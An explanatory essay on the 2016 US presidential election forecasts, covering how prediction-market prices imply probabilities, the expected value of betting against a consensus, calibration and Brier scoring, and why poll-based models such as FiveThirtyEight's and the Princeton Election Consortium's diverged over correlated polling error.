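# Betting Against a Consensus That Looks Like Groupthink: Calibration, Prediction Markets and the 2016 US Election

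## What is a bet against a consensus, and how are forecasts scored?

On 8 November 2016 the Republican Donald Trump beat the Democrat Hillary Clinton for the US presidency, although nearly everyone who had published a forecast had expected Clinton to win. Americans choose a president through the Electoral College, in which each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress. In all but two states, the candidate with the most votes takes all of the state's electors (*Electoral College*, a US government guide). A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electors and can win them while losing the national vote, as Trump did. The National Archives' *2016 Electoral College Results* lists 304 electoral votes for Trump and 227 for Clinton, but Clinton received almost three million more votes nationwide.

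Published forecasts had put Clinton's chance of winning between about 71 percent and more than 99 percent. Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight and published the 71 percent forecast, blamed "a certain amount of groupthink" in Harvard Gazette's *The puzzle in politics and polling* (2017). Silver argued that the people interpreting the polls were mostly in newsrooms in Washington, Boston and New York, and that they took conflicting data as pointing one way. Groupthink is agreement that comes from wanting to fit in with a group rather than from each member's own evidence. Herding is a broader term for moving one's stated forecast toward the forecasts of others for any reason, including sensible ones.

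One might conclude from this story that people should bet against a consensus that looks like conformity. To judge this rule, we need to know what such a bet costs, when it pays, and how to tell a good forecast from a lucky one.

### Prices as probabilities

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys a Trump contract for 18 cents gains 82 cents if Trump wins and loses the 18 cents if he doesn't. Traders read the 18-cent price as an 18 percent chance that Trump will win, called the implied probability. Kalshi, a US exchange, gives the usual explanation that people buy if they think the event is likelier than the price implies and sell if they think it is less likely, so the price settles where the two sides balance.

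The balancing price may not equal traders' average belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, the economist Manski (2004) analyzed a market of traders who care only about expected profit and so put their whole budget on whichever side looks cheap. At a price of 18 cents, each pair of opposing contracts takes 18 cents from the Trump side and 82 from the Clinton side, so 18 percent of the money must be on Trump. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, then 18 percent of traders put Trump's chance above 18 percent and the rest put it below. The price doesn't show how far above or below, so by Manski's formula the average belief could lie anywhere between the square of the price and twice the price minus that square. At 18 cents, that range is about 3 to 33 percent.

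That result depends on traders betting everything on the slightest disagreement with the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replaced them with cautious traders whose stakes grow in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price. The price then equals the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other plausible attitudes to risk, and with moderately scattered beliefs, the price usually stayed within a percentage point of the average, though the gap widened for prices near zero or one dollar. The assumption of cautious traders seems more realistic, and it makes 18 cents a decent estimate of what the people trading believe, though they may be wrong.

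Trading on real exchanges also has costs, which can distort the probabilities that prices imply. Just before the 2016 vote, according to the Deccan Herald, PredictIt, an exchange open to Americans, had Clinton at 80 percent and Trump at 22. Only one of them could win, so the two probabilities cannot both be right when they add up to 102 percent. Part of such a gap comes from the difference between the buying and selling prices. Traders may also pay fees. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports that until April 2025 Kalshi charged anyone who accepted a posted offer 0.07 × p × (1 − p), where p is the contract's price in dollars. On an 18-cent contract, that is about one cent.

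### Two ways to disagree

"Consensus" can mean the probability that most visible forecasters agree on, or the market price. Someone can disagree with either by thinking the favourite will lose, or by expecting the favourite to win but thinking the probability or price is too high.

A bet on an unlikely outcome can be worth making if the price is below the bettor's estimate of its probability. Suppose that on the eve of the election someone gave Trump a 29 percent chance and could buy contracts for 18 cents that paid $1 if he won. That was roughly the market price. PoliticalBetting's *One day to go and Betfair makes Hillary an 83% chance* (2016) had Trump at 16 to 17 percent on Betfair, a British betting exchange, on 7 November. By this person's estimate, each contract has a 29 percent chance of making 82 cents and a 71 percent chance of losing 18 cents. The average profit is 0.29 × 82 − 0.71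 × 18, or 11 cents. It always equals the bettor's probability in percent minus the price in cents, here 29 minus 18.

So the bettor expects an average profit of 11 cents on an outlay of 18, a return of about 61 percent, while agreeing with the consensus that Clinton will probably win. Someone who gave Trump only a 10 percent chance would take the opposite side, paying 82 cents for a Clinton contract they considered worth 90. To make a contrarian bet, one that pays if the consensus is wrong or overconfident, a bettor only needs to think the contract is worth more than its price plus fees, even if an upset seems unlikely.

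The expected profit of 11 cents depends on the 29 percent forecast being right. If Trump's chance was really 20 percent, the contract was worth 2 cents more than its price, and a one-cent fee would have taken half of that. If his chance was 12 percent, the buyer overpaid by 6 cents and got lucky. The contract paid the same dollar on election night in all these cases.

People often forget that a likely event may not happen. In *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse*, Dan Gardner, co-author with the psychologist Philip Tetlock of the book *Superforecasting*, describes how the former US Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin "almost had to pound the table" to make senior officials see that an 80 percent chance of something happening left a 20 percent chance that it wouldn't. Gardner and Tetlock use the term "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy" for judging a forecast wrong merely because the less likely outcome occurred.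 The same error can give contrarians too much credit, because on 9 November a person who had bought Trump at 18 cents on a hunch looked just like one who had worked out that the contract was underpriced.

### Calibration

An election happens only once, and nobody can observe how likely each outcome was, so we have to check a forecaster over a long series of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities.

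The idea of checking stated probabilities against outcomes comes from weather forecasting, where forecasters learn every day whether it rained. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and counted how often rain followed. When forecasters gave a chance below 20 percent, it rained 7 percent of the time. When they gave a chance of 80 percent or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasts were informative, since rain was more common after higher probabilities, but the high probabilities were much too high.

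Bürgi and colleagues ran the same check on more than 300,000 prices from Kalshi, on subjects from inflation figures to the Oscars. Events with higher prices happened more often, broadly in line with the probabilities the prices implied. The exception was contracts under 10 cents, whose buyers lost over 60 percent of their money because the events happened less often than the prices implied. That should worry anyone who plans to buy whatever the crowd dismisses, though an 18-cent contract is outside the range with the worst losses.

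Presidential elections provide far fewer forecasts to check. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave the underdog a 30 percent chance in twenty consecutive elections, which would take eighty years, the expected number of upsets would be six, but anything from two to ten would be unremarkable. That record is too short to reliably distinguish a forecaster whose 30 percent forecasts are right from one who should have said 20 percent. Scoring each state separately adds data, but less than the number of states suggests, because polling errors in neighbouring states tend to go in the same direction.

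Calibration is only one part of forecasting skill. Where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Good forecasts also move away from the average when there is reason to.

### The Brier score

Brier addressed this with a single score that rewards both qualities. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster scores 0 for being certain of what then happened, 1 for being certain of what did not, and 0.25 for any forecast of 50 percent.

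The table shows how three forecasts of a Clinton win score against what happened and against what most people expected to happen. The last column gives the average score each forecast would earn over many reruns of elections like this one if Clinton's chance really was 71 percent.

| Chance given to Clinton | Score after Trump's win | Score had Clinton won | Average if her chance was 71% |
|---|---|---|---|
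| 71% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 85% | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 98% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 0.28 |

Because the error is squared, the penalty rises steeply with misplaced confidence. BuzzFeed News' *Here's How We're Going To Grade The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016), which fixed its method before the vote to avoid accusations of changing the criteria afterward, gives the example of a state that Trump loses. A forecaster who gave him a 70 percent chance there takes a penalty of 0.49, and one who gave him an 80 percent chance takes 0.64.

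If Clinton had won, however, the 98 percent forecaster would have had the best score in the table. If her true chance was 71 percent, the most overconfident forecaster would have come out on top in 71 elections out of 100. Forecasting the true chance scores best only on average, over many forecasts. The average score worsens by the square of the distance between the forecast and the true chance, so the penalty for forecasting 98 percent instead of 71 is 0.27 squared, or about 0.07. Brier wrote that anyone who tries to beat the score with false certainty "is fooling nobody but himself". Weather forecasters had been shading their forecasts to suit whatever marking system their office used, and he wanted one under which a forecaster does best by writing down what he actually thinks.

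Counting correct calls doesn't measure how confident a forecaster was in each one. *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (BuzzFeed News, 2016) showed that Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium called the most states correctly, with 46 and the District of Columbia, but he had also given Clinton a 99 percent chance of winning the presidency.

Brier originally added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every score, and some forecasting sites still do. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* uses that scale, on which the 71 percent forecast of a Clinton win would score 1.01. Someone can also be right that a consensus is overconfident, and profit on average from betting against it, yet still be a worse forecaster than the consensus. Suppose Trump's true chance was 21 percent. The buyer described earlier, who estimated 29 percent, made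 a sound bet by paying 18 cents for a contract worth 21. But the market's 18 percent was a better forecast than the buyer's 29 because it was closer to 21. The buyer makes money on average, before fees, if the true chance is above 18 percent, but forecasts better than the market only if it is above 23.5 percent, halfway between the two estimates.

### Which consensus, and at what price?

Four kinds of source forecast the 2016 race. Poll-based models, such as FiveThirtyEight's, combine polls from many states and estimate how often the leader would win given typical polling errors. Markets such as Betfair and PredictIt produce prices. On Good Judgment Open, members of the public enter probabilities, and the site scores each member against the crowd's median, so a member can go against the consensus without staking money. Expert raters give states grades such as "lean" or "likely" for one party,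 and someone has to convert these grades into probabilities before scoring them.

The four do not always forecast the same event. *The 2016 PollyVote Popular Vote Forecast* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2016) assesses the PollyVote, which combined prediction markets, expert judgement and several other methods to forecast the national vote. The PollyVote had Clinton ahead throughout, and she won that vote. A bet on Clinton would have paid out on a popular vote contract but lost on a presidency contract.

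A contrarian can bet only at the market price. A reader who thought it absurd for a model to give Clinton a 98 percent chance could not buy a Trump contract for 2 cents. It cost about 18 cents, because traders were already far less sure than the model. Silver's complaint was about journalists who wrote as though Clinton could not lose. Even if groupthink had made them nearly certain she would win, a bettor who recognized it still had to pay the market price.

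Believing that others are herding does not by itself justify a bet against them, because the expected profit depends on the bettor's own probability and the price. The belief may be a reason to trust their number less, but the bettor still has to work out whether that number is too high or too low, and what number to use instead. In June 2016 Silver asked whether the "seeming consensus" against Trump ought to reassure people or make them nervous. To answer, *Donald Trump has a 20 percent chance of becoming president* (2016) used two models built on polling since 1972, which put his chances at 19 and 26 percent. Betting markets had him at 20 to 25 percent, so the models gave almost no reason to bet against the markets.

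## What chance did markets, models and forecasters give Trump in 2016?

Forecasts of Trump's chance of winning ranged from under 1 percent to almost 29 percent. They changed by the hour in the last days of the campaign, so each one has to be listed with its time as well as its source.

The Independent reported FiveThirtyEight's final forecast, issued early on the evening of Tuesday, 8 November, as 28.6 percent for Trump and 71.4 percent for Clinton. *Statistical Models and Uncertainty*, a set of notes for a university statistics course, reproduces the New York Times's list of rival forecasts from the day before the election. BuzzFeed News listed the last forecasts of several models when it graded them. The Conversation's *The madness of crowds, polls and experts confirmed by Trump victory* (2016) recorded market prices on election morning. Beckwith's *What Can Data from Good Judgment Open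 Tell Us* (2016) analyzed data from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

The table runs from the lowest chance to the highest and adds each forecast's Brier score, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Type | Trump's chance | Time | Brier score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton Election Consortium | Poll-based model | Under 1% | 7 November | Over 0.98 | *Statistical Models and Uncertainty* |
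| DeSart and Holbrook | Academic model | 1.4% | Last forecast | 0.97 | BuzzFeed News |
| HuffPost | Poll-based model | 1.7% | Last forecast | 0.97 | BuzzFeed News |
| Daily Kos | Poll-based model | 8% | Last forecast | 0.85 | BuzzFeed News |
| Slate | Poll-based model | 10% | Last forecast | 0.81 | BuzzFeed News |
| PredictWise | Combined market prices | 11% | 8 November, morning | 0.79 | The Conversation |
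| New York Times Upshot | Poll-based model | 15% | 7 November | 0.72 | *Statistical Models and Uncertainty* |
| PollSavvy | Poll-based model | 18% | Last forecast | 0.67 | BuzzFeed News |
| Betfair | Betting exchange | 20% | 8 November | 0.64 | Deccan Herald |
| PredictIt | Prediction market | 22% | 8 November | 0.61 | Deccan Herald |
| Hypermind | Prediction market | 25% | 8 November, morning | 0.56 | The Conversation |
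| Good Judgment Open | Public forecasts | 25% | Eve of the vote | 0.56 | Beckwith |
| FiveThirtyEight | Poll-based model | 28.6% | 8 November, early evening | 0.51 | The Independent |

All thirteen forecasts favoured Clinton, so a forecast of 50% for each candidate would have beaten them all, with a Brier score of 0.25.

### Several numbers for one model

Some of these forecasters published more than one figure, and the choice between them can change the ranking. The clearest case is Sam Wang's Princeton Election Consortium, which showed Clinton at 98 to 99 percent on 6 November. Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, acknowledged that a more cautious assumption about polling error would give about 95 percent, but he declined to change the calculation two days before the vote. He also thought the difference hardly mattered, because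 he aimed to help political activists decide where to focus their effort, and at either 91 or 99 percent he would have told them to leave the presidential race and work on the Senate.

On election morning, *Final Projections 2016* (Wang, 2016) put Clinton at 93 percent on the cautious assumption, down from 95, probably because Wang's measure of her lead had slipped from 2.6 points to 2.2. His last post therefore gave Trump a 7 percent chance, while the scoreboards still showed less than 1 percent. The lower figure is the fairer one to grade, since it was the site's standing forecast and Wang accepted it as his own. After the vote, he wrote in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Looking ahead* that all the forecasters had thought a Clinton win probable, "but I was most extreme".

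Sources also disagree about the final forecast from the model Drew Linzer built for Daily Kos, a political website. In Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016), Linzer put his final estimate of Trump's chance at about 12 percent. The Oxford Politics Blog listed the model at 13 percent on 7 November, while the New York Times scoreboard and BuzzFeed News both listed it at 8 percent. The model incorporated new polls as they arrived, so 8 percent was probably its last estimate and 12 percent the one Linzer reported. A week earlier, its estimate was 4 percent.

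In its final article, HuffPost (2016) gave Clinton a 98.2 percent chance of winning and said Trump had "essentially no path" to an Electoral College win. Clinton won 9.8 million of the model's ten million simulations of the election. HuffPost's state forecasts, which left out national trends, gave her a 99.3 percent chance in Pennsylvania, 99.2 in Michigan and 99.4 in Wisconsin, all of which Trump won.

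The New York Times model, the Upshot, gave Clinton an 84 percent chance on 7 November and 85 percent at the end. Its developers compared Trump's chance to that of a professional kicker missing a 38-yard field goal, which is common enough not to astonish football fans. FiveThirtyEight's estimate of Trump's chance moved much more, from 35 percent in the week before the election to 33 percent on 7 November and 28.6 percent at the close. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a better chance mainly because it allowed for larger polling errors. Linzer pointed out that every poll-based model had the same best guess, a Clinton win by 323 electoral votes to 215.

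### Markets and crowds

Trump's market price depended even more on when it was checked. In late October the FBI told Congress that it was looking at newly found emails in an investigation concerning Clinton, and PoliticalBetting reported that Trump's price on Betfair rose above 30 percent. After the bureau cleared her on the last weekend before the vote, his price fell to 16 or 17 percent overnight. Mike Smithson, who writes the site, thought both moves were too big, and he cashed in a bet on Clinton's electoral vote total at a profit rather than wait for the result. Sheth reported in *Hillary Clinton is hovering around 80% in the betting markets* that Trump was at 19 percent on Betfair the day before the vote and 21 percent on the morning of the vote. The 18 cents used earlier as an example of the market price is therefore within the range of the last two days, a little below the election-morning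 price.

Bookmakers' odds were close to those on the exchanges. Deccan Herald reported that on Election Day Ladbrokes gave Trump a 24 percent chance and Paddy Power gave him 22 percent. The best odds offered on Clinton that morning implied that she had about a 78 percent chance of winning.

Prices kept moving once counting began. Smarkets (2016), a London betting exchange, reported that its traders gave Trump less than a 10 percent chance midway through election night. That price would make the markets look as confident as Daily Kos, but it reflected early results that no pre-election forecaster had. The numbers in the table all come from before the count.

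PredictWise was a website that combined the prices of other markets, including Betfair, PredictIt and Hypermind, though Sheth called it a betting exchange. On Election Day all three markets gave Trump 20 percent or more, while PredictWise gave him 11, a price at which nobody on those exchanges could buy. The Democratic Strategist recorded the same 89 to 11 split at 3:12 that morning under the label "Prediction Markets". A plain average can't fall below every number that goes into it, so unless the other markets were far lower, PredictWise's statistical adjustment must have pushed the prices further toward Clinton. On this occasion the adjustment made the forecast worse, with a Brier score of 0.79 against 0.64 for Betfair alone.

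The prediction market Hypermind gave Trump a final chance of about 22 to 25 percent, depending on the source. The Conversation reported 25 percent on election morning, but researchers later gave Hypermind's last forecast a Brier score of 0.61, which corresponds to about 22 percent. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, by Hypermind's own Servan-Schreiber (2026), reports that the market's long-run record is well calibrated across 1,141 questions.

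Good Judgment Open ran 45 questions for the 2016 campaign with the Monkey Cage, a political science blog at the Washington Post, and 8,359 people took part. Beckwith found that members cited FiveThirtyEight more than any other website and suggested that this helps explain why the crowd gave Trump a better chance than most models did. If he is right, the crowd's 25 percent partly reflects FiveThirtyEight's 29 percent, and the two shouldn't count as independent evidence that Trump had a real chance.

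The crowd was much less prepared for how Trump won. On 8 November it gave him a 15 percent chance of carrying Pennsylvania and a 10.2 percent chance of carrying Michigan, and he carried both. It put the chance of a split between the popular vote and the Electoral College at 4.5 percent, which also happened. The crowd gave the correct answer a probability above 50 percent on 27 of 42 election questions just before the result came in.

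If there was only a 4.5 percent chance that the popular vote and the presidency would go to different candidates, then at least 20 of the 25 points the Good Judgment crowd gave Trump came from elections in which he also won the popular vote. The crowd was mostly imagining a national swing to Trump. FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton an 81.4 percent chance of winning the popular vote and a 71.4 percent chance of winning the presidency, so its model must have put at least a 10 percent chance on her winning the first and losing the second, which is what happened. That is more than twice the crowd's 4.5 percent for a split of any kind. The comparison is rough, because different people answered each of the Good Judgment questions.

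Metaculus, another site where the public enters forecasts, had a less cautious crowd. Anthony (2016), in *Metaculus on the election*, wrote a week after the vote that forecasts there had been over-confident, with many users giving Trump a 5 percent chance or less. Members lost a painful number of points on several election questions. Both sites kept score, yet Metaculus members ended up several times as confident as the other site's members, so keeping score did not by itself make a crowd cautious.

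### Expert ratings and panels

The two best-known handicappers on the New York Times scoreboard, the Cook Political Report and the Rothenberg report, gave no percentage. Both rated the presidency "Lean Democratic", the mildest grade short of a toss-up. In *Clinton will likely win the Electoral College*, Booker (2016) tallied Cook's state ratings of 7 November and found 278 electoral votes leaning to Clinton or better, 46 toss-ups and 214 for Trump. Trump could win every toss-up and still be ten votes short. Booker judged Trump's odds "incredibly slim" and named Colorado, Nevada and New Hampshire as states he might pick up. Trump lost all three but won the election by carrying Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin.

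A reader could conclude from the same ratings that Trump had a 5 percent chance, going by Booker's summary, or a 30 percent chance, going by the word "lean". The handicappers were not obviously wrong, since "lean" describes a race in which the favourite has a 70 percent chance.

270toWin's *Final Tally of Electoral Map Forecasts* (2016) tracked a range of other expert maps, and all but CNN's had Clinton past 270 electoral votes. Most had her well short of 270 when counting only the states they rated safe or likely. Larry Sabato's Crystal Ball, a forecasting service at the University of Virginia, had her winning 322 to 216.

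PollyVote, a project that averages many kinds of forecast, asked a panel of 15 political scientists to forecast Clinton's share of the two-party vote. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Popular Vote Forecasts*, counted 77 forecasts from the panel over the last 100 days of the campaign, of which 75 were too high. If the experts had erred independently around the right answer, about half the forecasts would have been too low, so something common to the panel made its members err in the same direction. The polls they were all reading are an obvious candidate. Their average error of 2.1 points was larger than the 1.5 points of the three previous elections. On the eve of the vote, the panel's forecast for Clinton was 52.2 percent, about a point above the 51.1 percent she received.

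PollyVote's overall average was 52.5 percent, and Decision Science News' *4:1 longshot Trump wins election* quotes PollyVote as giving Clinton a 99 percent chance of victory. The 99 percent almost certainly refers to the popular vote, so it doesn't belong in a table of chances of winning the presidency.

Traders on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run exchange, could buy contracts on the candidates' vote shares. Over the last 100 days of the 2016 campaign, prices there overstated Clinton's share by an average of 4.8 points, compared with an average error of 1.3 points in the previous six elections. Partly for this reason, Graefe (2017) called 2016 "a particularly bad case for prediction markets" in *Prediction Market Performance in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*. Betfair and PredictIt were closer than most models on who would become president, so whether markets did badly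 in 2016 depends on the contract.

A few academic models had Trump ahead. They predict the vote from factors such as economic growth and how long a party has held the White House, and mostly ignore the polls. Significance (2016) credits the political scientist Helmut Norpoth with predicting a Trump presidency months in advance from the results of the party primaries. Alan Abramowitz's model also favoured Trump, but Abramowitz disavowed it. Across nine models of this kind, Graefe and colleagues found an average forecast of 50.8 percent of the two-party vote for Trump, who got 48.9. Norpoth's forecast missed the vote by 3.6 points, more than the poll averages did. He predicted the right winner but wrongly expected Trump to win the popular vote, so his success is weaker evidence for his method than it first appears.

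### Which forecasts scored best

After the election, Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate?* (2016), by Pavel Atanasov and Regina Joseph, compared two poll-based models, HuffPost and Daily Kos, with three sources that drew on crowds, Good Judgment Open, Hypermind and PredictWise. Lower scores were better, and every source scored worse than 0.50 on the presidency. Good Judgment Open came first with 0.56, followed by Hypermind with 0.61, PredictWise, Daily Kos and HuffPost. Atanasov and Joseph concluded that crowds had been slightly less wrong than models, but warned that the pattern might not last. They disclosed that they had both worked on the Good Judgment Project, the forerunner of Good Judgment Open.

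The comparison lacked state-by-state predictions from FiveThirtyEight, the Upshot and the Princeton Election Consortium, which Atanasov and Joseph had requested but not received. Those three include both the most cautious model and the most confident one. FiveThirtyEight's 28.6 percent chance for Trump scores 0.51, which would have put it ahead of every crowd. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the crowds beat the models that were nearly certain of a Clinton win.

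They also asked whether the poll-based models had failed because they were biased towards Clinton or because they were overconfident. They reasoned that a model with a Democratic bias would have scored badly in every state Clinton lost. HuffPost's model had the best score in Arizona and Iowa, which Trump won, but it did worse than the others in Florida, North Carolina, Ohio and Pennsylvania, and this outweighed its advantage in the first two states. They took this as a sign of overconfidence.

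This is decent evidence that HuffPost's modellers were not tilting their numbers toward Clinton. It is weaker evidence about the polls that went into the model. HuffPost already had Trump leading by 2.3 points in Arizona and 3.2 in Iowa, so a model that was overconfident in any polling lead would have scored well in both states even if the polls favoured Clinton. The polls did favour her, as Linzer found that Trump's margin across all states was on average five points better than the polling averages. The models inherited this one-sided error and underestimated the chance of such an error.

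BuzzFeed News graded more forecasters on all the states, using one score that counted every state equally and another that weighted states by their electoral votes. FiveThirtyEight came first. The Upshot also did relatively well, as did PollSavvy, a forecast by a 16-year-old student and his statistics teacher. HuffPost and Daily Kos came last because both had been nearly certain that Clinton would win Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan. Every forecaster did worse on the weighted score. Even the best scores were worse than those of any prominent forecast in 2012.

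BuzzFeed News also tried a logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. The top and bottom of the ranking hardly changed, although Daily Kos fell further behind because of its confident forecast in Michigan. FiveThirtyEight ranked first in the presidential race under both rules, and its predicted margins between the candidates were the most accurate of the five sets that BuzzFeed News could compare. It did less well among the forecasts of the two-party vote share, partly because it underestimated Trump in strongly Republican states such as West Virginia. In the Senate races, its lead over the Upshot depended on the scoring rule.

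The two evaluations seem to disagree about Daily Kos. Atanasov and Joseph thought it did better on the states than on the presidency because its forecasts in Florida, North Carolina and Ohio were cautious, while BuzzFeed News put it near the bottom on the states. They probably differ because Atanasov and Joseph's main comparison used only the four states that all their forecasters had covered. This left out Michigan and Wisconsin, two of the states where Daily Kos was most confident and wrong.

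Wang was credited with 46 correct states, one more than FiveThirtyEight and nearly everyone else, because BuzzFeed News recorded him as giving North Carolina to Trump. But the map in his final post gave the state to Clinton by one point, with an uncertainty of one point either way. Going by that map, he got 45 states right, the same number as they did.

FiveThirtyEight came closest on the presidency under all of these scoring rules. Its Brier score was about 0.05 better than Good Judgment Open's, 0.10 better than PredictIt's, 0.13 better than Betfair's and almost half a point better than the Princeton Election Consortium's. Most of the models were more confident of a Clinton win than the markets were, and FiveThirtyEight was the only one in the table that was less confident.

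A bettor's choice of model determined which side to bet on. With Trump contracts at 20 cents, someone who believed FiveThirtyEight would have bought Trump, expecting to make about 9 cents per contract. Someone who believed the Upshot or HuffPost would have bought Clinton at 80 cents, expecting to make 5 or 18 cents respectively. The Clinton buyers would also have been betting against the market's odds, as contrarians do, but they would have lost their stake. Using a poll-based model to bet against the market in 2016 made money only for people whose model gave Trump a better chance than the market did.

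## Why did models reading the same polls disagree so much?

The models gave Clinton anywhere from a 71 percent to an over 99 percent chance of winning, but they largely agreed about how far ahead she was. Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016) compared the most cautious model, FiveThirtyEight's, with the most confident, the Princeton Election Consortium's. Both had her about 3 points ahead nationally, and they expected her to win 302 and 307 electoral votes respectively. They disagreed about how wrong the polls could be. Before the result, the article's author had suggested discarding these two models as outliers and averaging the rest, which would have excluded FiveThirtyEight's forecast, the closest to the result.

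### From a lead to a probability

A poll of 800 people can miss by a few points by chance, depending on who picks up the phone. Averaging many polls removes most of that error, because some polls err toward one candidate and some toward the other. It doesn't remove an error that the polls share. If every pollster reaches too few voters without college degrees, an average of a hundred polls will underrepresent them too.

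So the forecaster has to decide how large the shared error might be. Forecasters usually describe it by its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size. If errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds are smaller than one standard deviation. The forecaster then calculates how often an error would be large enough to mean that the trailing candidate is really ahead. The table does this for a 3-point lead.

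| Standard deviation of the shared error | Lead divided by standard deviation | Chance the leader wins | Chance of an upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 points | 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 4 points | 0.75 | 77.3% | 22.7% |

Doubling the assumed error from 2 points to 4 more than triples the underdog's chance, even if the polls stay the same. In *Explanations for that shocking 2% shift*, the Columbia University statistician Gelman (2016) gave the example of a lead exactly one standard deviation wide, which gives the leader an 84 percent chance, and pointed out that errors of one standard deviation happen all the time.

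The lead a poll shows also depends on the analysts' judgement. When several groups adjusted the same Florida poll in 2016, Gelman's group had Trump ahead by 1 point and the others had Clinton ahead by 1 to 4, a range of five points.

### States that fall together

Because a president has to win states, a model also needs an assumption about whether polling errors in different states are correlated. Suppose an underdog needs three states and has a 20 percent chance in each. If the errors are independent, the chance of winning all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If they are perfectly correlated, the underdog wins either all three or none, and the chance is 20 percent. If half of the variation in each state's error is common to all three, the chance is about 5 percent.

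The poll-based models' best guess left Trump with 215 electoral votes, 55 short of a majority. Florida and Pennsylvania, the two largest states he won despite being forecast to lose them, had 49 between them, so he needed at least three upsets. Models that treated errors in different states as independent made that look nearly impossible. HuffPost gave Clinton a chance of over 99 percent in each of Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. If the three results had been independent, Trump's chance of winning all three would have been about one in three million.

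According to FiveThirtyEight's post-mortem, the most important reason its model gave Trump a better chance than others did was that it allowed for correlated polling errors. Its simulations included national, regional and demographic errors, so when Clinton underperformed her polls in Michigan, she tended to do so in Wisconsin too. The actual errors were also correlated, with Clinton falling short of the site's polling averages by 4 points in Michigan and Minnesota, 5 in Pennsylvania and 6 in Iowa, Ohio and Wisconsin. She beat them in eleven states and the District of Columbia, but most of these were safely Democratic. She beat her California average by more than 5 points, which gained her no electoral votes.

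FiveThirtyEight based the size of the polling errors it allowed for on how far past polling averages had missed. Four days before the vote, when Clinton led by 3.3 points, the site warned that Trump needed only a normal-sized polling error to win. In the twelve elections from 1968 to 2012, national polling averages a week before the vote had missed the final margin by 2 points on average. The miss in 2012 was 2.7 points, but few people noticed because Obama was already ahead and won by more than the polls showed.

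The twelve misses ranged from 0.1 to 7.2 points, and their root mean square, used here as the standard deviation, is 2.7. With that value, the method in the table gives a candidate with a 3.3-point lead an 89 percent chance of winning the popular vote. FiveThirtyEight's final figure was 81 percent, so its model must have allowed for larger errors than the historical average.

One reason was the number of undecided and third-party voters. About 12 percent of the electorate had not committed to either main candidate in the final national polls, compared with 3 percent in 2012. If those voters split 3 to 2 for one candidate, the margin moves by 2.4 points at 12 percent of the electorate but only 0.6 points at 3 percent. Polls can't measure a choice that voters haven't made, but a modeller can allow for it by widening the range of outcomes when many people are still deciding.

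### Two models that trusted the polls more

Sam Wang at Princeton combined the state polls into a single number he called the Meta-Margin, which measured how far all the polls would have to shift in the same direction to make the race a toss-up. On 6 November it was 2.6 points in Clinton's favour. He then allowed for a typical error of 0.8 points, using a curve with fatter tails than the bell curve. A more cautious assumption of 1.1 points would have lowered his forecast to 95 percent. He found that he would have to assume an error of about 5 points to be as uncertain as FiveThirtyEight, and he could see no precedent for state polls missing by that much against a front-runner.

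Critics have accused Wang of treating the states as independent. One commenter on *Why election models didn't predict Trump's victory*, a primer on the discussion site LessWrong, called this "a completely ridiculous assumption" but hadn't checked whether Wang had made it. Replying to a reader of Princeton Election Consortium's *Politics & Polls #20*, Wang explained that he assumed independent states only in his daily snapshot of the race, and that his prediction then added a swing common to all of them. He accepted that this missed regional errors, such as one confined to the Rust Belt, but he blamed his failure mainly on a 4-point error across all the polls, made worse by his underestimate of how large such an error could be.

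Wang based his low estimate of correlated error partly on past accuracy. His snapshots had landed within a few electoral votes of recent results, and he calculated an average error of 0.6 points over six presidential elections. He also argued that random errors cancel out when polls are combined, so any remaining movement in the Meta-Margin over the campaign must reflect the correlated error. This reasoning fails if the error stays the same all year, because a constant error doesn't move the Meta-Margin. Wang later compared such an error to a scale that shows a weight with nothing on it.

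On election night, Sam Wang wrote on the Princeton Election Consortium site that he had underestimated the correlated error by a factor of five, which would make it 4 points instead of 0.8. In a later email to a New York Times reporter, also posted there, he said he had set the number in a script in May 2016 and neglected to revisit it. He added that an error of 2 points would have given Clinton a 68 percent chance, "which seems about right".

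Wang's two corrections, 4 points and 2, probably describe the same error, with the first measured on Clinton's lead and the second on one candidate's share of the vote. If one voter in a hundred switches from Clinton to Trump, her share falls by 1 point and her lead by 2. The email also puts her final Meta-Margin at 1.1 points, half the 2.2 in his last forecast. By Wang's own method, a 2.2-point lead with a 4-point error gives her a 69 percent chance of winning, almost exactly what he reported. So changing one assumption moved the most confident forecaster of 2016 to slightly below FiveThirtyEight's 71 percent.

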